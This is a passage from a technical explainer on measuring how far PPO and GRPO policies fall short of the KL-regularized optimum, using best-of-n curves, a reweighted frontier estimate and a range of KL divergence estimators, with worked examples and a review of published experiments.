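For uniform rewards, best-of-Poisson's weight closely resembles the optimum's exponential weight. At equal expected reward, best-of-Poisson uses at most 0.007 nats more KL than the optimum, compared with 0.019 nats for ordinary best-of-4. Khalaf and colleagues argue that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality, because any continuous reward can be converted to its quantile. That is true for win rate, but the conversion changes the reward and therefore the optimum, so the result has little bearing on expected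 reward when the original scores are normal or have a long upper tail.

### Estimating the frontier by reweighting

The proofs leave open how close best-of-n comes to the frontier for a particular language model, reward model and set of prompts. A researcher can estimate this directly from the pool of scored responses that produced the best-of-n curve. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, showed how in May 2026. Their starting point is that the optimum's reward gain is a covariance under the reference policy:

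optimal gain = Cov_ref( r, exp(r/β)/Z )

The optimum's expected reward is the average, over reference responses, of the reward times the weight exp(r/β)/Z. The weights average 1, so subtracting the reference policy's mean reward leaves exactly the covariance between reward and weight. The formula requires no samples from the optimum and no assumption about the shape of the reward distribution.

For a pool of N responses to one prompt, the calculation is as follows:

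1. Choose β and compute w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β) for each response. These weights add up to 1.
2. Estimate the optimum's reward as Σ w_i·r_i. Subtract the pool's plain average to get the gain.
3. Estimate the optimum's KL from the reference policy as Σ w_i·log(N·w_i).
4. Average the gain and the KL over prompts, using the same β for all of them.
5. Repeat with other values of β to trace the frontier.

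Monteiro Paes and colleagues write the third step as the estimated reward divided by β, minus the logarithm of the estimated Z. This equals the version in terms of weights, because log(N·w_i) is r_i/β minus that logarithm. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) uses the weights version, which shows the estimator's limits more clearly.

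Reweighting the pool of five responses from the previous section gives these points:

| β | Weight on the top response | Estimated KL (nats) | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 1.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.53 | 2.18 |
| approaching 0 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 2.20 |

Averaging gold scores with the same weights gives the gold reward of the policy that is optimal for the proxy. Repeated texts and tied rewards need no correction, because the method doesn't require continuous rewards.

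Monteiro Paes and colleagues also express the optimal gain as β times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the optimum to the reference policy and one in the reverse direction. Reward grows exactly with the square root of KL when rewards are normally distributed, because the two divergences are then equal, but this law doesn't hold for every distribution. Their claim that the formula disproves the square-root law therefore goes too far.

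The estimators were tested on a summarization task and a safety task. For most values of β, the estimated gain converged with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt. It converged more slowly at small β, because a few high-scoring responses receive most of the weight. With only 10 or 100 responses per prompt, the estimated frontier was too low and ended at too small a KL. The frontiers from 1,000 and 10,000 responses nearly coincided over most of the KL range.

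### What a limited pool hides

The last row of the table shows the limits of any pool. Once all the weight is on one response, the estimated KL is log N and the estimated reward is the highest in the pool. Neither estimate can go higher, regardless of the true frontier. The limit on the KL estimate is 9.21 nats for N = 10,000 and 6.91 nats for N = 1,000.

The estimate becomes unreliable well before that point. N·exp(−KL), using the estimated KL, is roughly the number of responses that carry the weight. For a pool of 10,000, it is about 500 at 3 nats, 25 at 6 nats and 3 at 8 nats. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' frontier for the safety task extends to 9.14 nats, where the number is about 1.

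Their main finding is that best-of-n lies on or near the frontier at every KL. On the safety task, the largest gain was 2.764 for the estimated frontier and 2.722 for best-of-n, with n going up to 10,000. But as β approaches zero, the estimated frontier's reward becomes the average highest score in a pool of 10,000, which is also the expected reward of best-of-10,000, so the two would agree at that end for any reward distribution. The agreement at 2 or 3 nats is better evidence, because hundreds of responses per prompt support the estimate there.

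If rewards are normally distributed, the highest of 10,000 draws averages 3.85 SDs above the mean. At the same KL divergence of 8.21 nats, the true optimum averages 4.05 SDs above the mean, so best-of-10,000 gets 95% of the optimal gain. A frontier estimated from pools of 10,000 can't include the remaining 5%, because its average reward never exceeds 3.85 SDs above the mean.

Near its right-hand end, the estimated frontier drops below the best-of-n curve. In the pool of five, best-of-5 has a KL of 0.81 nats and an estimated reward of 2.20, but the reweighted frontier reaches only 1.86 at the same KL. No policy can beat the true frontier, so a crossing like this means the pool is too small. To check the estimate, one can recompute the frontier from half the pool and discard the part that moves noticeably.

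Phan and colleagues prove that, for any pool size, the expected KL estimate exceeds the optimum's true KL by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. A numerical search suggested that the largest possible excess is closer to 0.15 nats. There is no matching limit on how far the estimate can fall short, because the true KL can be much larger than log N.

A second theorem in the same paper supports using the estimated frontier as a yardstick. Picking a response from a fresh pool with probabilities w_i is soft best-of-n with n = N. This policy's expected reward is exactly the average of Σ w_i·r_i over many pools, and Phan and colleagues show that its true KL is no larger than the average KL estimate. Each point on the estimated frontier therefore has, on average, the reward of a real policy and at least that policy's KL, so the estimated frontier lies on or below the true one, apart from sampling noise.

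### When some prompts deserve more KL than others

So far, the comparison has treated one prompt at a time. But the usual objective penalizes the KL averaged over prompts, and Aouad and colleagues limit the same average. A policy may therefore have a large KL on one prompt and almost none on another. The optimum does this whenever it improves the objective, because it applies the same β to every prompt and raises each prompt's KL until another nat would add only β to the expected reward.

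With continuous rewards, best-of-n with a fixed n has the same KL divergence from the reference policy on every prompt, even if all the responses to a prompt have nearly equal rewards.

Suppose rewards are normal on every prompt, with an SD of 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half. At n = 64, best-of-n and the optimum with the same average KL compare as follows:

| | Best-of-64: KL | Best-of-64: gain | Optimum: KL | Optimum: gain |
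|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with SD 0.5 | 3.17 | 1.17 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Prompts with SD 1.5 | 3.17 | 3.52 | 5.71 | 5.07 |
| **Average** | **3.17** | **2.34** | **3.17** | **2.82** |

For normal rewards, the KL at a given β is proportional to the variance, so the optimum has nine times as much KL on the high-variance prompts. This lowers the reward somewhat on the other prompts but raises it much more on the high-variance ones. Best-of-64 gets 83% of the optimal gain, compared with the 93% it would get if all the prompts had the same SD.

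For normal rewards, the extra loss can be calculated from the prompts' SDs. Best-of-n's average gain depends on their mean, which is 1.0 here, while the optimum's gain depends on their root mean square (the square root of the average squared SD), which is 1.118. The ratio is 0.894, and multiplying it by 93% gives 83%. A researcher can estimate this ratio from a few dozen scored responses per prompt before running any comparison.

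PPO trains on all the prompts together with one β, so its objective favors moving further on prompts where reward varies more. In this example, a PPO policy with a gain of 2.6 at 3.17 nats would be 11% above the best-of-n curve but still 8% below the optimum. A PPO policy can therefore beat the best-of-n curve without being optimal, and a policy that matches the curve can still fall short of the optimum.

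Varying n from prompt to prompt removes most of best-of-n's shortfall from the tilted optimum. Using best-of-4 on the low-variance prompts and best-of-823 on the others nearly matches the optimum's KL on each group and achieves about 94% of the optimal gain. This requires an average of about 410 samples per prompt instead of 64.

To save computation, Raman and colleagues developed a method that chooses n separately for each prompt. It draws a few responses to each prompt, estimates the reward distribution, and gives the remaining samples to the prompts where they should add the most reward. The method usually beat a fixed n at the same total number of samples, and it was competitive with fixed-n runs that had 20% more samples. This confirms that prompts differ in how much they benefit from extra samples. The comparison doesn't measure the loss at equal KL, because the KL added by one more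 sample depends on n. Going from n = 4 to n = 5 adds 0.17 nats, while going from 64 to 65 adds 0.02.

With pass/fail rewards, the loss can be much smaller. Suppose the reference policy solves half the problems 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Best-of-8 solves 78.3% on average, and the optimum at the same average KL solves 79.3%. Best-of-8 is exactly optimal for each problem alone, but it corresponds to a β of 0.40 on the harder problems and 0.18 on the easier ones, so it is not optimal across the whole set.

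Plotting win rate avoids the problem when rewards are continuous. Reward quantiles then have the same uniform distribution on every prompt, so the policy with the best average win rate has the same KL for each one, as best-of-n does.

### Which curve to use

If the vertical axis is win rate and ties are rare, the best-of-n curve is within one percentage point of the frontier, so there is no need to estimate the frontier separately. A policy trained to maximize reward may still fall below this curve even if nothing went wrong in training, because maximizing reward is a different objective from maximizing win rate.

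If the axis is reward, it is best to draw both curves from the same pool and compare PPO with the higher one at each KL. Apart from sampling noise, both lie on or below the true frontier, so the higher one is closer to it. At low and moderate KL, the higher curve is usually the reweighted frontier, which accounts for the size of the rewards and the differences between prompts. As the KL approaches log N, the best-of-n curve becomes the higher one.

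A PPO policy below the higher of the best-of-n curve and the reweighted frontier falls short of the tilted optimum by at least its distance from that curve. If it is above the best-of-n curve but below the reweighted frontier, it uses KL better than best-of-n does but could still improve. A policy above both curves may or may not be optimal, and checking requires a larger pool.

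## Placing a PPO policy on the same graph and measuring the gap

A trained PPO policy is a single point on the graph of reward gain against KL. Its KL has no formula like best-of-n's, so both coordinates have to come from samples:

1. Pick prompts that PPO didn't train on, and draw the best-of-n pool for each of them from the reference policy.
2. Draw at least one response to each of the same prompts from the PPO policy.
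3. Score PPO's responses with the reward model that best-of-n selects on, and subtract the reference policy's average score on those prompts.
4. For each PPO response, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under the PPO policy and subtract the same sum under the reference policy. The average of these differences is PPO's KL.

### Matching the conditions

The comparison should use held-out prompts because PPO may have fitted its training prompts, while best-of-n has no training stage. Both methods must also use exactly the same reward. The PPO procedure in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a fixed amount of reward from any response that reaches the length limit. If best-of-n ranked responses by the reward model score alone, without this penalty, the two methods would be optimizing different rewards. The length limit should also match, because KL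 adds up over tokens.

The effect of sampling settings on KL is easier to overlook. Temperature rescales the next-token probabilities, and values below 1 favour tokens that are already likely. Suppose the reference policy chooses between two tokens at every step, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 changes these to 0.96 and 0.04, which adds 0.024 nats of KL per token, or 4.8 nats over 200 tokens, without any training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues list a setting T, apparently the temperature, that ranges from 0.3 to 1.0 across their PPO runs, so part of the difference in KL between those runs could come from sampling.

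Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, can cause a worse problem. If the reference policy is truncated this way, the discarded tokens have zero probability, and a PPO policy that ever uses one has an infinite KL from the reference. Coste and colleagues generated responses with a top-p of 0.9 but used 1.0 in PPO training. The simplest remedy is to sample both models at temperature 1 without truncation. Otherwise, the log-probabilities in step 4 must account for the sampling settings.

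### Estimating PPO's KL from samples

The calculation in step 4 is the log-ratio estimator, often called k1. It is unbiased, but it can be negative for a single response or when averaged over a small sample. Schulman's *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020) describes two alternatives that are never negative. The squared estimator, k2, is half the square of the log-ratio. The other, k3, is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is the reference policy's probability for the response divided by PPO's. The expected value of ρ over PPO's samples is 1, so k3 is also unbiased.

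How well they work depends on how far the policy has moved. The table gives the mean and SD of each estimate for a single response, assuming that the log-ratio is normally distributed, as it is for the tilted optimum when rewards are normal:

| True KL (nats) | Plain log-ratio | Squared (k2) | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.45 | 0.105 ± 0.15 | 0.1 ± 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 ± 1.4 | 1.5 ± 2.0 | 1 ± 2.1 |
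| 10 | 10 ± 4.5 | 60 ± 47 | 10 ± 22,000 |

Close to the reference policy, k2 and k3 are about three times as precise as the plain log-ratio. By 10 nats, a typical level for this comparison, k2 gives six times the true KL. k3 is useless there because ρ is almost zero for most responses, so k3 returns the plain log-ratio minus 1, and the missing nat comes only from extremely rare responses with an enormous ρ.

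Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) found the same pattern in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews and estimated its KL on 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, the plain log-ratio averaged 6.76 nats with an SD of 0.16, and k3 averaged 6.28 with an SD of 2.54. They attribute k3's low average to numerical instability, but missing a few of the rare responses would also lower it.

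They recommend a third approach, a Rao–Blackwellized estimator. At each position in a sampled response, it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, then sums these values over the response. The estimate is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than the plain log-ratio. In the film-review test its SD was 0.11, which the plain log-ratio would need about twice as many responses to match. The plain log-ratio was already accurate to about 2%, though, so either is good enough for placing a point on the graph.

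k3 is much safer when applied to each token and then summed, because the probability ratio for one token is rarely extreme. Even then, it is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy whose KL is being measured, as PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* documentation points out.

Using different estimators for the two methods can make the comparison invalid. Coste and colleagues calculated best-of-n's KL with the formula but estimated PPO's with the squared estimator, and cut off their PPO plots at a KL of 150. If they squared the log-ratio of the whole response, a value of 150 corresponds to a true KL of at most √300, or about 17 nats. They warn that the two scales differ, and their conclusions about reward ensembles don't depend on matching them, but readers can't use those graphs to measure PPO's gap.

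### Nats per response and nats per token

The best-of-n formula gives KL in nats per response, but training software often logs an average per token. A PPO policy that averages 0.05 nats per token over 200-token responses has a KL of 10 nats per response. Plotted at 0.05, it would seem to lie far above the frontier, where no policy can be.

Brown and colleagues show that the KL of the whole response equals the expected sum of the token-level KLs. Multiplying the average per-token KL by the mean response length therefore gives the response KL, provided the average pools all tokens. This goes wrong if the software averages within each response first. For example, a 100-token response at 0.02 nats per token and a 300-token response at 0.06 total 2 and 18 nats, for a mean of 10. Averaging the two rates and multiplying by the mean length gives only 8. Summing the token-level KLs over each response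 before averaging avoids the problem.

### A good estimate can give a wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL, and an estimator that gives the right value doesn't necessarily give the right gradient. Changing the weights changes both the log-ratio of each sampled response and the probability of sampling it. If the estimate is part of the loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the change in the log-ratio. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in a number of open-source projects and papers.

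If the plain log-ratio is added to the loss, the gradient that automatic differentiation computes for it averages exactly zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, as PPO usually does, gives the correct gradient. Putting k3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, gives on average the gradient of a token-level KL in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained one. The tilted optimum is then no longer the target of training, though the policy's reward and KL can still go on the graph.

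*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested these choices by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on maths problems. With the plain log-ratio, training was stable when the estimate was in the reward but unstable at several values of beta when it was in the loss. With k3, training collapsed when the estimate was in the reward but was stable when it was in the loss, despite the biased gradient.

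The squared estimator, k2, has the opposite properties to k3. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that its value is biased but its gradient is correct, provided that the samples come from the current policy. The paper therefore combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. The KL logged during training may thus come from an estimator chosen for its gradient, so it is safer to measure the finished policy's KL again.

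### Checkpoints of one run or finished runs at several betas

One point isn't enough to judge PPO in general, so researchers usually trace a curve. Saving checkpoints during a single run and plotting each one, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues did, takes little compute. The curve shows how much reward that run had obtained by the time it reached each KL, but not what PPO can achieve at that KL, because an early checkpoint is still moving toward an optimum at a higher KL. A run with a larger beta that finished at the same KL might have obtained more reward. Checkpoints also share their run's random variation, so they are far from independent measurements. For runs with no KL penalty, they are the natural choice, since there is no beta to vary.

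The alternative is to train one run to completion for each of several betas. Each point then shows the policy PPO reaches for a specific objective, which can be compared with that objective's tilted optimum. This requires a full training run per point, and noise between runs can hide the curve. Brown and colleagues did this for summarization and dialogue, with each run taking about five hours on four GPUs. Reward didn't rise steadily with KL, which they attributed to training noise that they lacked the resources to average out.

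The noise varies a lot between set-ups. Coste and colleagues averaged their main PPO results over three random seeds but used one seed elsewhere because they saw little variation. Amini and colleagues, using a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO, repeated the same training five times with the plain KL estimator and got widely varying rewards and KLs. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator made the runs much more consistent. In a sweep of 18 models per estimator with betas from 0.01 to 0.1, 76% of the models on the best reward–KL trade-off were trained with the Rao–Blackwellized estimator. A gap measured from one run could therefore be due to an unlucky seed or a noisy estimator.

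Settings such as the learning rate and batch size also matter. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' safety experiment, the best PPO run gained more than twice as much reward as the worst. A fair test of PPO needs a sweep over these settings, because best-of-n has almost nothing to tune and any yardstick would compare well with a poorly tuned PPO run.

The sweep can also make PPO look better than it is. If 15 settings were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the highest score would average 1.7 standard deviations of that noise above the true level. The usual precaution is to choose the settings on one set of prompts, rerun them with new seeds, and report the new runs on other prompts.

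Averaging reward gain and KL across seeds can also create a gap where none exists. With normal rewards and an SD of 1, a policy that gains 2 at 2 nats and one that gains 4 at 8 nats are both optimal. Their average is a gain of 3 at 5 nats, which is below the frontier's 3.16. Measuring each run's gap separately and then averaging the gaps avoids this error.

### Reward lost at equal KL and extra KL at equal reward

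The length of a vertical line from the PPO point up to the frontier is the reward lost at equal KL. The length of a horizontal line from the point left to the frontier is the extra KL that PPO used to reach its reward. Either line can end at the best-of-n curve instead.

Suppose rewards are normal with an SD of 1, and a PPO policy gains 1.5 at 10 nats:

| Compared with | Gain at 10 nats | PPO's share of that gain | KL needed to gain 1.5 | PPO's extra KL |
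|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted optimum | 4.47 | 34% | 1.1 nats | 8.9 nats |
| Best-of-n | 4.27 (n ≈ 60,000) | 35% | 1.3 nats (n ≈ 9) | 8.7 nats |

The policy achieved about a third of the reward gain possible at its KL, and it used about nine times as much KL as it needed for that gain. The second figure follows from the first because the optimal gain grows with the square root of KL. A policy with a share s of the optimal gain could have earned the same reward with a share s² of its KL, and here 0.34² is about 0.11. Even for a policy with 90% of the optimal gain, 19% of the KL is unnecessary.

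Whether to report the loss of reward or the extra KL depends on what the KL represents. The loss of reward matters more if the KL is a fixed allowance, and the extra KL matters more if it stands for unwanted side effects of training. Measuring the loss of reward at 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt, while measuring the extra KL at a reward gain of 1.5 takes about nine, so the extra KL is often the only gap that researchers can measure with best-of-n.

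### The shortfall on the objective

Neither comparison uses beta. If the PPO run had one, a third measure is how far the policy falls short on the objective it was trained on:

shortfall = β·log Z − (PPO's expected reward − β·PPO's KL)

Dividing this by beta gives PPO's KL divergence from the tilted optimum, KL(π ‖ π*), by the shortfall identity. With many prompts, log Z is averaged over them. Beta must be in the same units as the reward. If the training code divided rewards by 2 before applying the penalty, the effective beta on the original scale is twice the one in the settings file.

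If rewards under the reference policy are again normal with mean 0 and SD 1, and β is 1/3, the tilted optimum gains 3 at 4.5 nats. Its score, β·log Z, is therefore 3 − 4.5/3 = 1.5. A PPO policy that gains 2 at 5 nats scores 2 − 5/3 = 0.33. The policy falls short by 1.17, so its KL divergence from the optimum is 1.17/β = 3.5 nats.

Nearly all of that is reward lost at equal KL, since the frontier at 5 nats is 3.16 and the policy is 1.16 below it. But a policy can have a large shortfall without losing any reward at equal KL. For example, a policy that gains 1 at 0.5 nats is exactly on the frontier but scores 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83. This is 0.67 below the optimal score, and the policy is 2 nats from the optimum, because it stopped too early for this beta.

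### Why log Z is hard to estimate at small beta

The obvious estimate of Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the best-of-n pool. Like the reweighted frontier, it becomes unreliable at small β, when rare high-scoring responses dominate the average. With normal rewards, half of Z comes from responses scoring more than SD²/β above the mean. When the SD is 1 and β is 1, about one response in six scores that high. At a β of 1/3 it is one in 740, and at 0.1 it is about one in 10^23.

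The resulting error tends to make PPO's shortfall look too small. An average of exp(r/β) can't exceed its largest term, so the estimate of β·log Z never exceeds the highest reward in the pool. For 1,000 responses with standard normal rewards, that maximum averages 3.24. At a beta of 0.1, the true β·log Z is 5, so the estimate understates the shortfall by at least 1.76 on average.

Best-of-n's score on the objective can't exceed β·log Z, so the amount by which it beats PPO's score is a lower bound on PPO's shortfall. In the example with β = 1/3, best-of-200 gains 2.75 in reward at a KL of 4.30 nats, for a score of 1.31. PPO scored 0.33, so its shortfall is at least 0.98, compared with a true value of 1.17.

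Sequential Monte Carlo can give a much tighter lower bound on log Z than a plain pool of the same size, because it steers its samples towards high rewards. It grows many responses in parallel, a few tokens at a time. At each stage it estimates how promising each partial response is, copies the promising ones and drops the others. Multiplying together the average weights from all the stages gives an unbiased estimate of Z, even if the guesses about partial responses are poor, though better guesses make it less noisy. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, which is why the method gives a lower bound.

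An upper bound on log Z is harder to get. If one of the responses in the calculation is an exact sample from the tilted optimum, and the algorithm keeps it through every stage, the average of the logarithm is too high instead of too low, so the true log Z lies between the two averages. Rejection sampling can supply the exact sample when beta is moderate, but at small beta it takes too many draws. Sequential Monte Carlo then gives only a lower bound on how far PPO falls short, so it can't show that PPO is close to the optimum.

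## How large the measured gaps are

Since 2020, researchers have compared PPO with best-of-n at known KL divergences in at least five experiments, and best-of-n did better in all of them. The size of PPO's shortfall is less certain, because most of the papers plot their results without giving the numbers. In one paper that tabulates reward gains for both methods, PPO's best run reached 77% of best-of-n's highest gain on one task and 56% on another.

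### PPO at default settings, mostly without a KL penalty

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* compared the two methods in 2020, and Gao and colleagues followed two years later with a much more systematic experiment. Their main subject was overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. To study it, they ran both methods against the same reward models and recorded the KL divergence throughout:

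1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters on human-written examples of following instructions. This was the reference policy.
2. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher score as the preferred one.
3. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs.
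4. They optimized against the proxies with best-of-n, for n up to 60,000, and with PPO.

PPO ran mostly at default settings, and only one set of runs had a KL penalty.

Two short formulas fitted the gold reward well. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, they are

best-of-n: gold gain = d·(a − b·d)

PPO: gold gain = d·(a − b·log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients a and b separately for each method, and both vary with the size of the proxy reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.) Both curves rise and then fall, with best-of-n peaking at d = a/(2b) and PPO at d = exp(a/b − 1). They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then found that it held up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the reference policy.

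PPO's shortfall from the tilted optimum is a gap in proxy reward, and Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted proxy reward well. With both PPO and best-of-n, proxy reward eventually grew roughly linearly with d, the square root of the KL divergence. If both lines were exactly straight and started at zero, PPO's gain would be the same fraction of best-of-n's at every KL. The measured curves bend at low KL, so no single fraction describes them, and the paper doesn't give one.

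"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, and it plots the two methods on different horizontal scales. In best-of-n, doubling n adds about 0.69 nats once n is large. Without a KL penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run that had reached 5 nats after 1,000 steps would be at about 20 nats after 2,000. A policy with 6 billion parameters accumulated less KL over the same number of steps than one with 1.2 billion.

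PPO earned more proxy reward at a given KL with a KL penalty than without one, so the penalty-free runs fell further below the frontier than they had to. The penalty did not measurably improve gold reward at a given KL, and it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so Gao and colleagues left it out of all their other runs. That choice suited a study of overoptimization, but it makes the main graphs a poor guide to how much proxy reward PPO loses when its objective includes a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues also warn that the result for the penalty could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

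### Tuned PPO and GRPO against an estimated frontier

A May 2026 experiment by Monteiro Paes and colleagues comes closer to what the yardstick requires. All its PPO runs had a KL penalty, the team tried many settings, and the graph shows the reweighted frontier as well as the best-of-n curve. The team also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that scores each response against other responses to the same prompt instead of training a value function.

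There were two tasks:

- **Safety.** The reference policy was Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that its developers made by fine-tuning Mistral-7B. The prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset of requests designed to draw out harmful answers. The reward model was another copy of Zephyr-7B, trained on people's judgements of which of two responses was safer.
- **Summarization.** The reference policy was Pythia-1B, with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The reward model was also based on Pythia-1B.

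For each prompt, the team drew 10,000 responses from the reference policy to estimate the frontier, and it varied n from 1 to 10,000. It calculated best-of-n's KL with Beirami and colleagues' estimator instead of the simple formula. It trained 13 PPO and 13 GRPO policies on the safety task, and 15 of each on summarization.

The paper lists the highest reward gain that each run reached. The table shows the best run for each method and adds the median run, with each gain as a share of the frontier's highest:

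| | Safety: gain | Safety: share | Summarization: gain | Summarization: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| GRPO, median run | 2.066 | 75% | 0.253 | 65% |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| PPO, median run | 1.698 | 61% | 0.145 | 37% |

These percentages compare the highest gains each method reached anywhere in the measured KL range, not gains at equal KL. The range runs from 0 to 9.14 nats for safety and from 0 to 7.96 nats for summarization, and PPO may have peaked at a lower KL than the frontier did. The frontier never falls as KL increases, so at the KL where PPO's best safety run peaked, the estimated frontier was at most 2.764 and PPO's share of it was at least 75%. The share may have been smaller at other KLs. The paper's graph shows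 PPO and GRPO well below the frontier at every KL tested, but the tables give no values for particular KLs.

On summarization, PPO's true share of the frontier's highest gain could be closer to half than the table suggests. The two best PPO runs, with gains of 0.214 and 0.212, were so noisy that the team left them out of its main graph. The maximum of a noisy curve also tends to be too high. The PPO curve in the main graph appears to come from the run that gained 0.187, which is 48% of the frontier's highest gain.

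The absolute gains on the two tasks aren't comparable, and the summarization gains are oddly small. If rewards were normally distributed, the best of 10,000 responses would be 3.85 SDs above the mean, so a gain of 0.385 implies an SD of only 0.1. On the usual preference scale, a reward model with so little spread would give a preference probability near 50% for most pairs of summaries. Either the rewards were rescaled, which would not affect the percentages, or the scores were close to a ceiling. A ceiling would matter because the frontier would be almost flat at high KL, so a policy could come close to it while using much more KL than it needed.

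### Whether better tuning would close the gap

On the safety task, PPO's best run came within 2% of GRPO's best, but PPO was less reliable. GRPO's gains ranged from 1.886 to 2.117, and PPO's from 0.918 to 2.084. On summarization, three of the 15 PPO runs gained almost nothing. Someone who trained only one PPO policy at one of these settings could therefore have measured almost any gap.

The two sweeps were not matched, so they don't show that GRPO is the better algorithm. On the safety task, GRPO used batches of 256 and PPO used batches of 32, and larger batches generally make training less noisy.

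The range of betas may also have limited PPO's gains on summarization. GRPO did best there with a beta between 0.03 and 0.1, where ten runs gained from 0.249 to 0.282. Its four runs with a beta of 0.001 or less gained from 0.175 to 0.225. PPO's betas went no higher than 0.02, and the three PPO runs that gained almost nothing had the three lowest betas, all 0.005 or less. PPO might have done better with a stronger penalty, although the same beta doesn't necessarily have the same effect in two different training programs.

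The paper's table lists five GRPO runs on summarization with identical settings, which give a rough idea of the noise. Four gained between 0.249 and 0.256, and the fifth gained 0.277. This variation of about 10% is too small to account for a PPO shortfall of 45%, but it is large enough to make a difference of a few percentage points between two methods meaningless.

On the safety task, tuning seems less likely to close the gap. The 13 GRPO runs covered betas from 0.003 to 0.02 and 8 to 64 responses per prompt, and none exceeded 77% of the frontier's highest gain. PPO's best run was almost level with them, so both algorithms stopped about a quarter below best-of-n. They were tuned separately, but both are policy-gradient methods that started from the same model and used the same reward.

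### Rewards that a program or a small classifier can score

Learned reward models are noisy and expensive, so two other teams compared the methods on simpler rewards. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a reward based on response length, log(tokens / 1,024), which had no errors for a policy to exploit. The reference policy was PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and the prompts were Reddit conversations. The team trained PPO several times with different penalties and learning rates, and compared the methods only at KLs below 10 nats.

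Best-of-n produced longer responses than PPO at the same KL. The true gap was probably somewhat larger than the plotted one, because the team calculated best-of-n's KL with the formula log n − (n−1)/n. This formula overstates the KL when responses tie on reward, and here responses with the same number of tokens tie.

The same paper repeated the comparison with a learned reward for helpful and harmless replies. This reward model matched human preferences on 71% of held-out pairs. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged how often each method's replies beat the reference policy's, and best-of-n again had the highest win rate at a given KL. The length experiment measures only how well each method optimized its reward, but this result also depends on how much of the improvement carried over to the judge, which was not the reward model being optimized.

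Mudgal and colleagues also tested a blockwise method, which repeatedly samples several continuations of a few tokens each and keeps the one that a learned value function rates highest. With six continuations per block, it roughly matched the length and KL of best-of-50. A method can therefore reach about the same point on the graph as best-of-n without drawing whole responses and discarding all but one.

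The second team, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024, *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*), trained models to write positive film reviews, starting from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on reviews. The reward was a sentiment classifier's probability of "positive". They ran PPO with a software library's default settings and several values of beta. On 512 test prompts, best-of-n had a higher reward and win rate than every trained policy at a given KL.

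Their ranking of the trained policies depends on the vertical axis. The team pooled the policies from four training methods and picked out the Pareto front, which consists of the policies that no other policy beat on both measures at once:

| Training method | Share of the front, reward against KL | Share of the front, win rate against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| PPO | 33% | 4% |
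| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 10% | 42% |
| BoNBoN | 7% | 4% |

DPO trains directly on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, and BoNBoN, from Gui and colleagues, trains a model to imitate best-of-n. PPO's drop from 33% to 4% fits its objective, which rewards a higher average score, with no extra reward for winning more comparisons. PPO will therefore tend to look worse on a graph of win rate than on a graph of reward.

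Variational best-of-n, the method that the paper proposes, offers an unusually direct test of PPO, because PPO does the training. Only the reward changes. Let F be the probability that a reference response scores below a given response. A simplified version of the method's objective is

(n−1)·E_π[ log F ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the KL-regularized objective with (n−1)·log F as the reward and a beta of 1. Its tilted optimum is therefore proportional to π_ref·exp((n−1)·log F), or π_ref·F^(n−1). When no response is likely to repeat, this optimum is exactly the best-of-n distribution, so any distance between the trained policy and best-of-n is a shortfall from the target PPO was given. Amini and colleagues found that policies trained on this objective came closer to best-of-n than ordinary PPO policies did, but still fell short of it. They estimated F from a limited number of reference responses,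 so a small part of the remaining gap could come from errors in the reward.

### Evaluations that don't match the KL

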